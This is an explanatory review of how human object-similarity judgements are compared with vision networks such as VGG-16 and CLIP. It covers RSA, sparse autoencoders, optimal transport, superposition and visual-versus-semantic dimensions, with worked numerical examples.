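*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of agreement between networks that earlier work often treated as one. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to extract features, called concepts, from two networks. Translation means that one network's concepts can be used to reconstruct the other network's activations for the same image. Concept consistency means that the two networks' concepts match one to one, with the same values for the same image.

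In theory, each property implies the other if the autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly and no two sets of concept values produce the same activations. Real autoencoders don't fully meet these conditions, so Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders on three vision networks with different objectives and measured both kinds of agreement.

| Training objective, in addition to reconstruction | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
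|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Training for translation produced only weak concept consistency, and training for consistency did not improve translation. Two representations can therefore agree well overall without their parts matching, and even when the parts do match, it may not be possible to reconstruct one representation from the other. The comparison between people and VGG-16 raises a similar issue, although RSA does not measure translation and this study compared networks only with each other.

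Dhimoila and colleagues also tested whether their alignment score, the average of the two scores in the table, agreed with human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one network, then chose which of two sets of images came from the matching concept in another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for concepts with high alignment scores as for those with low scores, and 2.75 times as high as for concepts from autoencoders trained without an alignment objective.

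This supports the score as a measure of what people recognise in the top images. But like the labels and visualisations of VGG-16, it can't detect animals that score low on an "animal" concept.

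## Why similar similarity matrices can rest on different dimensions

It is tempting to read a correlation between two similarity matrices as evidence that both systems use the same properties. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The similarity matrices of people and a network correlate.
2. Two similarity matrices correlate only if the same properties produced them.
3. Therefore, people and the network use the same properties.

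The similarity matrices of humans and VGG-16 correlate moderately, at 0.55. Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee shared dimensions, because rotating the axes of an embedding leaves every similarity unchanged. In the paper that introduced SRF, Mahner and colleagues give the example of a dog whose representation is more like a cow's than a car's. The reason could be animacy, naturalness, real-world size, shape or something nobody has thought of.

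Imperfect correlations leave even more room for different properties. This can happen in several ways, which call for different tests.

### Properties that occur together

Most furry things in photographs are animals, so a network that responds to fur can produce much the same similarity matrix as a person who thinks about animals.

Suppose a collection has 20 photographs, ten of which show animals. Nine of the animals are furry and the tenth is a frog. The only other furry thing is a hat. For people, two images have a similarity of 1 if both show animals and 0 otherwise. For the network, the similarity is 1 if both show something furry and 0 otherwise. The table gives the counts for the 190 pairs.

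| | Both furry | Not both furry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Not both animals | 9 | 136 | 145 |
| Total | 45 | 145 | 190 |

The two similarity matrices correlate at (36 × 136 − 9 × 9) / (45 × 145) = 0.74, although the network has no "animal" dimension. Comparing the dimensions directly also does little to reveal this difference, because "furry" and "animal" correlate at 0.80 across these photographs, as high as the best match between a human dimension and a VGG-16 dimension.

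Now suppose the 20 photographs show five furry animals, five animals without fur, five furry objects such as hats and rugs, and five objects without fur. The correlation between the matrices falls to −0.02. Neither system has changed, so the earlier 0.74 depended on which photographs the researcher used.

### Broad categories

Two systems can agree about broad categories and disagree about everything within them. Suppose that category membership accounts for 55% of the variance in both similarity matrices, and that the rest, such as which animals are most alike, is unrelated. The matrices then correlate at 0.55. VGG-16's actual score could therefore come from sharing only broad categories with people, or from agreeing with them moderately at every level.

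Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, devised a way to tell these possibilities apart. In RSA, the researcher specifies which objects correspond, so people's representation of a dog is always compared with the network's representation of a dog. Takahashi and colleagues instead tried to work out the correspondence from the distances alone. If a network places each animal in the same position relative to other objects as people do, its representation of a dog should be recognisable without a label.

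Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, and D′_kl is the distance between objects k and l for the network. Γ_ik is the weight that the assignment moves from human object i to network object k. Every object has the same total weight. The sum is small when pairs of objects that are close together for people go to pairs that are close together in the network, and distant pairs go to distant pairs.

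The table shows invented distances between three objects for people and two networks.

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat–car | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| dog–car | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

For network A, the correct assignment has a mismatch of 0 and swapping the cat and the dog raises it to 0.44, so the method matches all three objects correctly. For network B, both assignments have a mismatch of 0.11, so the method can't distinguish the cat from the dog. It can still identify the car, because swapping the car and the cat raises the mismatch to 6.33. Network B therefore matches people only at the level of categories, even though its distances correlate with the human distances at 0.97.

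Takahashi and colleagues applied the method to the 1,854 THINGS objects and 24 trained networks. They took the human distances from a SPoSE embedding of the 4.7 million choices, and the network distances from each network's final layer before the output. They counted a human object as matched if the largest share of its weight went to the same object in the network, and as matched by category if that share went to any object in the same category, out of 20 categories. The table gives approximate results, with the matching rates for the best networks in each group.

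| Training | Correlation with people (RSA) | Objects matched | Matched by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling images apart, without labels | 0.4 | Chance | Chance (15%) |
| Class labels | 0.4 | 10% | Over 40% |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 0.5 | 20–26% | 50% |

Networks trained with and without labels had almost the same RSA scores, but only those trained with labels matched individual objects. Part of the comparison also held the architecture and training images constant, because three networks first learned to tell ImageNet photographs apart and were then trained further with class labels. The further training raised their RSA correlation from about 0.4 to 0.45, and it raised the matching rate of two of them from chance to about 10%.

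The search for the best assignment is difficult, so a low matching rate can mean that the search failed. When Takahashi and colleagues used the lowest-cost assignment, many networks trained with labels or captions also matched at chance. They therefore also examined the assignment with the most correct matches among 500 attempts. Most of the networks trained with labels or captions then reached about 10%, but the best network trained without either reached only 1.46%. This selection uses the correct answers, but it gave every network the same advantage.

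The networks trained to tell images apart shared some broad structure with people. Their best assignments matched about 25% of objects by category, and clusters formed from their activations agreed with human categories about as well as clusters from networks trained with labels. This broad structure probably explains much of their RSA correlation.

Optimal transport can reveal disagreement within categories, but a perfect match would not show that the dimensions agree. The method uses only distances, and rotating an embedding's axes leaves those unchanged.

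### Properties that contribute little variance

A property affects an RSA score in proportion to how much it makes the similarities vary. Suppose half the objects in a large collection are animals, half are round, and the two properties are unrelated. One system gives every animal a value of 1 and every round thing a value of 0.5. Being animals adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the similarity of two objects, and being round adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Variance scales with the square of these amounts, so roundness contributes one sixteenth as much variance as "animal", or 1/17 of the total. A second system that ignores roundness would still correlate with the first at √(16/17) = 0.97.

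The variance a property contributes can be a poor guide to whether a system uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the penultimate layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the examples formed two clusters that reflected only the easy feature.

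The networks did use their representation of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with one feature, the network's answer for that feature flipped while its answer for the other stayed the same. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift, as one would expect if it occupied less variance. Teaching the networks the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also occupied less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

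Similar differences appeared in vision networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. In the last pooling layer, which combines information from across the image, colour accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers, while shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have such connections. Both kinds of network learned all three features and learned colour fastest. An RSA comparison between them would therefore give most weight to colour in one network and shape in the other, even though they do the same task. The difference between the architectures is not fixed, since ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape when the images contained three objects and the task also involved comparing them.

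*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies how RSA relates to what a network computes, using deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Some constraints on a network's representation leave only one possible similarity matrix for a given task. When both networks are under the same such constraint, RSA gives stable results. Without such constraints, the similarity matrix can vary widely, and RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the networks computed the same function. The result doesn't apply directly to VGG-16, which isn't linear, but it shows that the problem can arise even in very simple networks.

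### Mixed and divided properties

Several network dimensions can together produce roughly the same similarities as one human dimension. For example, to compare photographs of a robin, a fox, a tortoise and a ruler, people might use a single "animal" dimension, while the network uses colour, outline and background.

| Photograph | Human: animal | Network: orange | Network: round | Network: on grass |
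|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tortoise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For people, a robin, a fox and a tortoise have a similarity of 1 to each other because all three are animals. In the network, the robin and the fox are both orange, the robin and the tortoise are both round, and the fox and the tortoise are both on grass, so each pair also has a similarity of 1. A ruler has a similarity of 0 to all three in both systems. The two similarity matrices therefore correlate perfectly, although each network dimension leaves out one animal and correlates with the human dimension, "animal", at only 0.58.

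Single units can also mix several properties, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In an example from Longon and colleagues, one network combines features 1 and 2 in one unit and features 3 and 4 in another, while a second network combines 2 and 3 in one unit and 4 and 5 in another. If the features are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the best-matching units share one of their two features and correlate at only 0.5.

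Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to RSA. They represent a network's activations as y = Az, where z lists the values of n features and A mixes them into a smaller number of units, m. The similarity of two images is then

y_i · y_j = z_iᵀ (AᵀA) z_j

The matrix AᵀA describes how strongly the features overlap in the network's units. If the features are unrelated and equally variable, the RSA correlation between two networks depends on how similar their AᵀA matrices are. Two networks with identical features can therefore have a low correlation if they mix those features differently.

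When each network mixes the features at random, the expected correlation is close to m/(m + n). For example, two networks that each compress the same n = 1,000 features into m = 100 units would correlate at about 0.09. If each image contains only a few of the features, one can often still recover all the feature values from the compressed activations.

The reverse error is more relevant to the argument about shared properties. Two networks that share only half of their features can get a higher score than two that share all of them. With 1,000 features per network, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.14 for a pair that shares half its features and has 400 units per network, compared with 0.09 for a pair with identical features and 100 units per network. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations using CKA, which has the same expected value as RSA under their assumptions.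 Random mixing is a worst case, since networks with similar training may mix their features in similar ways.

Some evidence suggests that mixing affects comparisons with the brain. Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict human brain responses to photographs from the activations of two image classifiers. When they first used autoencoders to separate the activations into sparse features, the predictions improved by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures come from one person, and the results for three others were very similar. The improvement is consistent with superposition, although the autoencoders may again have created some of the similarity.

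### Which mechanisms apply to VGG-16

In the human–VGG-16 comparison, raters judged some of VGG-16's dimensions to be both visual and semantic, which is direct evidence of mixed dimensions.

The comparison also shows that an animal-related network dimension can correlate well with a human one without tracking animals, since the network dimension was high for cages and mesh. It may track some property that often occurs with animals, such as a pattern of fine lines or the bars of an enclosure. The mismatch is well supported, but this explanation is a conjecture, because Mahner and colleagues did not identify the property and their three examples of edited images did not include an animal.

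Indirect evidence suggests that some dimensions contribute little variance. In the cumulative analysis, adding the 30 network dimensions that matched people worst seems to have changed the overall correlation only from about 0.54 to 0.55. If they had added much variance unrelated to human judgements, the correlation would have fallen. These dimensions probably have little influence on the network's similarities, so whether they matched would barely affect the overall score.

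It is unclear how much of the 0.55 comes from broad categories. Takahashi and colleagues did not include VGG-16, although several of their networks were also trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A simple test would be to correlate the human and VGG-16 similarities separately within each category. If the correlations among animals, among foods and so on were all close to zero, broad categories would explain most of the score.

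Superposition in VGG-16 is also a conjecture. Testing it would require estimating how many features the 4,096 units in the network's penultimate layer represent.

### What the correlation still shows

A correlation of 0.55 across 1,854 varied objects still means that something about the objects must affect both systems. VGG-16 had no human similarity judgements to learn from, and randomly shuffling the objects in one matrix would bring the correlation down to about zero. Fur can stand in for "animal" only because furry things usually are animals, so a network that uses fur has learned a real regularity, even if people group the exceptions differently.

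Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that separately trained systems often share relational structure. In one experiment they describe, researchers matched images with words by comparing the internal geometry of a vision model and a language model, without any paired examples. The method classified 51.1% of images correctly in a ten-class collection, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp caution that the shared structure may come from the conditions under which people produce all such data.

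A stricter measure than RSA supports a stronger conclusion. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as two representations approached perfect similarity on its measure, they became almost certain to support nearly equal accuracy on a task, but representations with low similarity often performed equally well too. The measure allows the two representations to differ by a rotation, so even a perfect score would not show that their individual dimensions match.

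Choosing images that separate correlated properties can make RSA more informative. In the earlier example, adding frogs, rugs and other exceptions reduced the correlation between the "animal" and "fur" matrices from 0.74 to −0.02. If a network still agreed with people on those images, fur alone could not explain the agreement.

Another approach is to vary one property within a single kind of image. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compares networks such as CLIP with people, using eleven quadrilaterals ranging from regular to irregular. It measures how different two shapes seem to people by how quickly and accurately they spot the odd one in a group. Every image shows a four-sided figure, so differences between animals and tools, or between indoor and outdoor backgrounds, can't produce the correlation between networks and people.

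Some ambiguity remains even with balanced images. Suppose a network has a single dimension that averages "animal" and "furry". On the balanced set of 20 photographs, its similarity matrix would correlate at 0.64 with both the human "animal" matrix and a matrix based only on fur, so testing both hypotheses would reveal the mixture. This works only for properties that the researcher has thought to include, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no property added. Ten such properties have 1,024 combinations, some of which, such as a furry hammer, are hard to find in ordinary photographs.

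## Visual and semantic dimensions, and the choices they drive

A network that groups photographs by fur is using a visual property, while a person who groups them by whether they show animals is using a semantic one. Mahner and colleagues looked for this difference across all the dimensions of the two embeddings and report that human dimensions mostly reflect what objects are, while VGG-16's more often reflect how they look. They call the network's tendency a visual bias.

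### What counts as visual or semantic

A visual dimension reflects how things look, for example their colour, shape or texture. A semantic dimension reflects what things are or what people know about them. Mahner and colleagues count softness as semantic because it is something people know about an object. A mixed dimension, such as "green and organic", reflects both kinds of property.

Many dimensions are hard to classify as visual or semantic. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), a paper on language models that also process images, lists labels for 66 human dimensions. Some labels are clearly one or the other, such as "red" and "animal-related". Others combine a visual property with a semantic one, such as "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "paper-related or flat". Most wooden things in photographs are brown, so the top images for a "wood"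 dimension and a "brown" dimension could look similar. The use of the word "semantic" also varies, and this paper applies it to all 66 dimensions, including "red", "white" and "black".

The instructions to raters also affect the counts of visual and semantic dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked online participants to label dimensions from many networks. Participants were to choose "semantic" if the top images shared an object or concept, "visual" if they looked alike without sharing one, or "both" or "neither". Under this rule, a dimension whose top images are all ferns can't count as purely visual, even if the network responds only to their colour.

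### How the raters classified the dimensions

The two experts who judged whether the dimensions were interpretable also classified each one as primarily visual, primarily semantic, a mixture of both, or unclear, based on the images with the highest values on that dimension. They agreed 81.86% of the time, less often than on interpretability, and the third rater again settled the disagreements.

Most human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The raters rated five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35%) and six of VGG-16's 70 (8.57%) as unclear. These unclear dimensions are too few, and too similar in number, to account for the difference.

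Some of the raters' agreement would occur by chance. Suppose each rater used the four labels for 50%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the dimensions. Two raters assigning them at random would agree 35.5% of the time, so 81.86% would be about 72% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is good but leaves many doubtful cases. The online participants in the 2026 study were less consistent: the median participant agreed with the majority label for 67% of dimensions. They had less experience with such images than laboratory members, and many of the dimensions they saw had no clear interpretation. The laboratory raters may also have agreed more because they shared ideas about what dimensions look like.

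The raters didn't know whether a dimension came from people or a network, but they may sometimes have been able to guess. The human embedding has one photograph of each object, while VGG-16's has 13, so several photographs of the same object among the top images would have suggested that the dimension came from the network.

Uninterpretable dimensions have about twice as much weight in VGG-16 as in people, though still a small share of the total (8.02% versus 3.83%). Mahner and colleagues describe these shares as explained variance, but they calculated them by adding up each dimension's values across the images. They conclude that sparsity and non-negativity do not guarantee interpretable dimensions.

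### Other networks and earlier layers

VGG-16 might have been unusual, so Mahner and colleagues simulated choices for four more networks, fitted an embedding to each, and had the raters classify those dimensions too. ResNet-50 and DenseNet are image classifiers with newer architectures. Barlow Twins used the ResNet-50 architecture but learned, without class labels, to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, while CLIP learned from captions.

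All four networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. ResNet-50 and Barlow Twins have the same architecture, but only ResNet-50 learns from class labels, so this bias does not depend on labels in networks of that kind. All four also gave more weight to uninterpretable dimensions than people did.

CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the other networks. It was trained with captions, which often describe what things are and what is happening to them, and this could encourage more semantic dimensions. But CLIP also learned from a larger and more varied set of images, so the captions may not be the reason. Mahner and colleagues mention both possibilities and call for a systematic comparison. The results for the other networks make it unlikely that only VGG-16 has the bias, but they aren't fully independent evidence because they all used the same fitting method.

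Mahner and colleagues also examined the first, third and fifth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks. The bias towards visual dimensions was strongest in the first block and weakest in the penultimate layer. This gradient supports the ratings, because early layers respond mainly to simple features such as edges and colours, and random labelling would not have produced it.

The comparison between layers isn't exact because, in the convolutional blocks, Mahner and colleagues averaged each feature over all positions in the image before simulating choices. Averaging keeps the amount of green in a photograph but discards its location, so it probably removes more information about shape than about colour. This step could explain some of the difference between the early layers and the penultimate one.

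### Did the instructions make people more semantic?

The experiment described earlier, in which a second group considered the whole image, suggests that the THINGS study's instruction to focus on the object did not make the human dimensions more semantic. The instruction could have done so by leading people to think about what the object was and pay less attention to the rest of the photograph.

Mahner and colleagues excluded 91 of the 713 participants for answering too fast, which left 276 in the object group and 346 in the whole-image group.

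The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872. The noise ceiling was 0.874 for the object group and 0.896 for the whole-image group. If these ceilings measure how reliable each group's answers were, the highest correlation to expect between the groups is √(0.874 × 0.896) = 0.885. The observed correlation is more than 98% of that, so the instruction to focus on the object had little or no effect.

However, both instructions let people use any property to choose. Someone told to consider the whole image can still reject the hammer because it isn't an animal. The experiment rules out one explanation for the semantic emphasis, but it does not show how people would choose if asked to judge by appearance.

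### The text-embedding check

The raters might have been biased, so Mahner and colleagues also tested the labels with a method that needs no raters. They used a text embedding, which is learned from written language and represents words that occur in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers. The embedding should make it easy to predict which objects are animals, because "dog" and "cow" occur in similar sentences. It should be less useful for predicting which objects are yellow, because "lemon" and "taxi" usually occur in different kinds of sentences.

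*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this assumption. The study used representations from a language model to predict human choices on the THINGS objects, then calculated how often the predictions failed when each human dimension dominated the choice. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colours. Predictions also often failed when texture or shape dominated.

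Mahner and colleagues ran the check in several steps:

1. They limited VGG-16's embedding to the 1,854 photographs that people had seen.
2. They removed every dimension that raters had called mixed or unclear, from both the human and the network embeddings.
3. They predicted each remaining dimension from the 300 numbers that the text embedding gives for each object's name, testing the predictions on objects left out of the fitting. This gave one R² per dimension.
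4. They adjusted R² for a dimension's position in the embedding, because sparser dimensions are harder to predict whether they are visual or semantic.
5. They classified dimensions above a chosen R² as semantic and those below it as visual, and compared the result with the raters' labels.

The measure of agreement was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of semantic dimensions that the method classifies correctly and the percentage of visual dimensions that it classifies correctly. If 40 of 50 dimensions were semantic, calling all 50 semantic would give an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The text embedding achieved a balanced accuracy of up to 90% for the human dimensions. For every model, the best threshold was an R² between 20% and 30%.

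The paper describes the outcome in ways that are hard to reconcile. The main text reports "a similar pattern of visual bias", which suggests that the check confirmed the difference between people and networks. The supplement reports "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks", which suggests that the two did not differ. A figure caption in the supplement instead describes a visual bias in the human raters that applied equally to human and network dimensions.

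Suppose semantic dimensions have an average R² of 0.40 and visual ones 0.10. If 80% of human dimensions and 50% of network dimensions are semantic, the overall averages are 0.34 for people and 0.25 for the network. A check that reproduced the visual bias should show a gap like this. If the supplement means that R² was similar overall in people and networks, the check did not reproduce the bias and may even be evidence against it.

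The supplement might instead mean that dimensions with the same label had similar R² values in people and networks. The thresholds fit this reading, because they suggest that the raters separated visual from semantic dimensions at about the same point for every model. If so, the raters did not call a dimension visual more readily when it came from a network. That would support the supplement's conclusion that rater bias alone can't explain the results, and networks could still have a larger share of visual dimensions.

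Either way, the check supports the labels more than it supports the difference in their proportions. It leaves out mixed dimensions, although VGG-16 differs from people partly in having a larger share of them. In their study of many networks, Mahner and colleagues also report that word embeddings confirmed the participants' labels, which again supports the labels themselves. The claim that VGG-16 has a visual bias still depends mainly on the raters' classifications.

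The text check also can't separate properties that usually occur together. Names such as "dog", "cat" and "bear" predict fur almost as well as they predict being an animal, so a dimension that responds only to fur could have a high R² and look semantic. The check would then understate the network's visual bias. It could also overstate that bias, because each name describes a kind of object, not a particular photograph. A dimension that reflects an indoor setting could have a low R² even if the network has learned something meaningful about rooms.

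### Removing one dimension at a time

The share of dimensions that are semantic doesn't show how often semantic dimensions decide a choice. A system could have many semantic dimensions that rarely matter and a few visual ones that matter constantly. Mahner and colleagues therefore removed each dimension in turn from the embedding and measured how much the probability of the choice changed. For a triplet in which i and j stay together, the relevance of dimension d is

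relevance of d = p(i, j) − p(i, j without d)

Both probabilities come from the softmax formula that SPoSE and VICE use. The calculation leaves the other dimensions as they were.

Suppose the photographs show a curled-up cat, a hedgehog rolled into a ball, and a ladder. For a person, the cat and the hedgehog have a similarity of 2.0, of which 1.5 comes from an "animal" dimension and 0.5 from a "round" dimension. The ladder has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, from other dimensions. The probability of keeping the cat and the hedgehog together is

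exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(0.5) + exp(0.5)] = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65 + 1.65) = 0.69

Now suppose a network has the same total similarities, but "round" contributes 1.5 and "animal" contributes 0.5.

| Dimensions in the embedding | Person: cat–hedgehog similarity | Person: probability | Network: cat–hedgehog similarity | Network: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Without "animal" | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
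| Without "round" | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The person and the network both leave out the ladder, with the same probability. Removing the "animal" dimension reduces the person's probability of leaving it out to chance, while the network still favours leaving it out. Removing "round" has the reverse effect. The person's choice therefore depends mainly on a semantic dimension and the network's mainly on a visual one, even though their choices and all three pairwise similarities are identical.

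Mahner and colleagues applied this method to a random sample of 10 million triplets. For each triplet, they identified the most relevant dimension and counted how often it was semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. In the human embedding, the most relevant dimension was usually semantic. In VGG-16's embedding, visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant. Humans' emphasis on semantic dimensions was even stronger in these choices than in the dimension ratings. They also found that a sizeable fraction of matching choices involved strongly different representations.

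Mahner and colleagues also looked for the triplets on which people and VGG-16 differed most. In some of these, visual dimensions affected the human choices too.

Counting only the most relevant dimension can exaggerate a difference. If removing a semantic dimension lowered the probability by 0.20 in every triplet and removing a visual one lowered it by 0.18, the count would be 100% semantic, even though the two mattered almost equally. Part of the stronger semantic emphasis in human choices could come from this method. But the same method gave a different result for VGG-16, so it can't alone explain why people and the network differ. Averaging the relevance of all semantic dimensions and all visual ones would better show the size of the difference.

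Removing one dimension at a time can also miss dimensions that support the same choice. Suppose two images have a similarity of 8, with 4 from each of two dimensions, and both have a similarity of 0 to the third image. The probability of keeping the two images together is over 0.99. Removing either dimension lowers it only to 0.96, but removing both lowers it to 0.33. Each dimension would seem almost irrelevant, although together they determine the choice. If one system spreads a property over several dimensions and the other does not, the method will tend to underestimate the property's importance in the first system.

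### Vision or the judgement task?

The semantic emphasis in human choices might come from how people see objects or from how they decide which one is odd. A person can notice that a fire engine and a tomato are both red and still decide that colour doesn't matter. VGG-16's simulated choice follows directly from the activations in one layer, with no separate step for deciding what matters. Takahashi and colleagues argue that the odd-one-out task encourages people to choose by meaning instead of appearance, which would favour networks trained with labels or captions.

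Mahner and colleagues also caution that VGG-16's visual strategy may reflect how human vision solves core object recognition, the rapid identification of objects despite changes in position, size or viewpoint. How far people rely on a similar visual bias when they recognise objects is an open question. Mahner and colleagues add that even if the network were a good model of recognition, it would still fail to capture the mental representations that similarity judgements measure.

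Brain recordings give some support to the idea that judgements add to what the visual system provides. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) compared 16 people's judgements of 96 photographs with brain activity recorded from four people, focusing on inferior temporal cortex, a large region in the visual system that responds to objects. Images that produced similar activity there tended to look similar to people, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Both the brain activity and the judgements separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies.

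The judgements, however, reflected the differences between humans and other animals, and between natural and man-made objects, more strongly. Activity in the human region also resembled activity in the same region in monkeys more than it resembled human judgements. Mur and colleagues suggest that the region may contain detectors for visual features that separate biologically important categories, while other brain systems add further divisions more flexibly. If so, some of the semantic emphasis in the THINGS choices would arise outside the visual region that researchers often compare with deep networks.

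Mahner and colleagues point out, however, that CLIP predicts activity in human visual cortex better than many networks do and has a smaller visual bias. Better models of high-level vision may therefore also be more semantic. This evidence is only suggestive, because CLIP differs from the other networks in several ways.

The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world* summarises the findings more broadly, describing humans as focused on meaning and AI as focused on visual characteristics. The evidence comes from five image networks and one kind of judgement, so it doesn't show that people would favour meaning in every task.

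Asking people a different question would help to separate vision from judgement. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an odd-one-out task with more than one version. In one, participants chose which two of three objects looked most alike and were encouraged to think about size, colour and shape. In another, they chose the two that were most alike conceptually and were encouraged to think about use and function. With enough choices of each kind for the THINGS photographs, researchers could fit a separate human embedding to each. If the appearance embedding had about as many visual dimensions as VGG-16's, and they matched the network's closely, the visual bias would largely reflect the question people had answered. If clear mismatches remained, such as cages and mesh on an animal-related dimension, the task alone could not explain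 them.

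## Evidence from other networks and from language models

The clearest mismatches, such as the animal-related dimension that was high for cages and mesh, come from a few pairs of dimensions in one layer of VGG-16. The ratings of four other image networks suggest that VGG-16's visual bias is common, but don't show whether those networks' dimensions fail on particular objects in the same way. Studies of many more networks and of language models bear on this question, although most test something weaker than object-by-object agreement.

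### Prediction, matching and agreement on the same objects

When researchers say that a network shares a human dimension, they can mean three things. The weakest claim is that they can predict the dimension from the network's activations. They fit a weighted sum of the activations to the human values and test it on new images. They can then use the predicted dimensions to estimate people's similarity judgements for those images. A stronger claim is that the network has a similar dimension of its own, which a method such as VICE recovers from the network without any human data. The strongest claim is that the two dimensions are high for the same objects and low for the same objects.

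Researchers can predict a human dimension well from a network that has no matching dimension. In the earlier example of a robin, a fox, a tortoise and a ruler, every animal was high on two of the network's three dimensions ("orange", "round" and "on grass") and the ruler on none. Multiplying each value by a weight of one half and adding the results therefore gives exactly 1 for each animal and 0 for the ruler. This predicts "animal" perfectly, although none of the network's dimensions stands for animals. The weights come from the human data, and the network itself may never combine the three properties in this way.

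Prediction also gets easier as the number of activations grows. VGG-16's penultimate layer has 4,096 units, more than twice the number of objects in THINGS (1,854). With one photograph per object, a weighted sum of these activations can usually reproduce any set of values for the objects exactly, even random ones. Accuracy is therefore informative only for objects left out of the fitting.

A matching dimension can differ from the human one on many objects. In the earlier example with 100 objects, a dimension could miss a fifth of the animals and still have a correlation of 0.75 with the human one.

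### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Chen and Bonner (2025, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*) and other researchers found that what many networks share resembles activity in human visual cortex more closely than what is specific to one network. Mahner and colleagues (2026) asked what the shared part contains. They used 162 vision models, including VGG-16, and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS object. For each model, they computed the similarity of every two photographs from the distance between their penultimate-layer activations. They then split each similarity matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions, much as SRF does but with the number of dimensions fixed in advance.

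This gave 8,100 dimensions. To find out how widely each one was shared, Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total agreement. The universality of a dimension is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models:

universality = (1/161) Σ cos²(w, w′)

In this formula, w lists the dimension's values for all the photographs, w′ lists the values of its partner in another model, and cos is cosine similarity. If two dimensions each have a value of 1 for 20 photographs and 0 for the rest, and they share 16 of those 20 photographs, the squared cosine is (16/20)² = 0.64. Non-negative dimensions overlap somewhat by chance, so the researchers also corrected the scores using shuffled photographs.

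The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues fitted the same model repeatedly, the median agreement was 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of the agreement the method could be expected to find. A score of 0.54 could mean that a dimension has a fairly good match in every model, or an excellent match in about half of them and none in the others. This image-by-image comparison shows that dimensions differ between networks, as well as between networks and people.

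The scores did not depend much on the choice of photographs or models. With photographs from ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual viewpoints, the models' ranking correlated at 0.81 with the original ranking. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, so training produces the shared dimensions.

### What the shared dimensions contain

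Online participants labelled 1,059 representative dimensions after looking at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. They labelled 80% of the most shared dimensions as semantic or as both semantic and visual. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of sharing.

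This is compatible with the finding that VGG-16 and four other networks have a visual bias, because the dimensions that networks share can be mostly semantic even if each network also has many dimensions that are visual or hard to interpret. Mahner and colleagues measured how much removing each dimension worsened the reconstruction of a model's similarities. This loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a median correlation of 0.08 within models. The dimensions specific to one network therefore affect its similarities about as much as the shared ones.

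The study also tested whether a dimension gives similar values to different photographs of the same kind of object, which the VGG-16 study did not do systematically. It used η², the share of a dimension's variance that comes from differences between kinds of object rather than between photographs of the same kind. This invented example has two photographs of each kind of object.

| Photograph | Dimension A | Dimension B |
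|---|---|---|
| Dog, first photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, second photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Frog, first photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Frog, second photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer, both photographs | 0 | 0 |
| **η²** | **1.00** | **0.25** |

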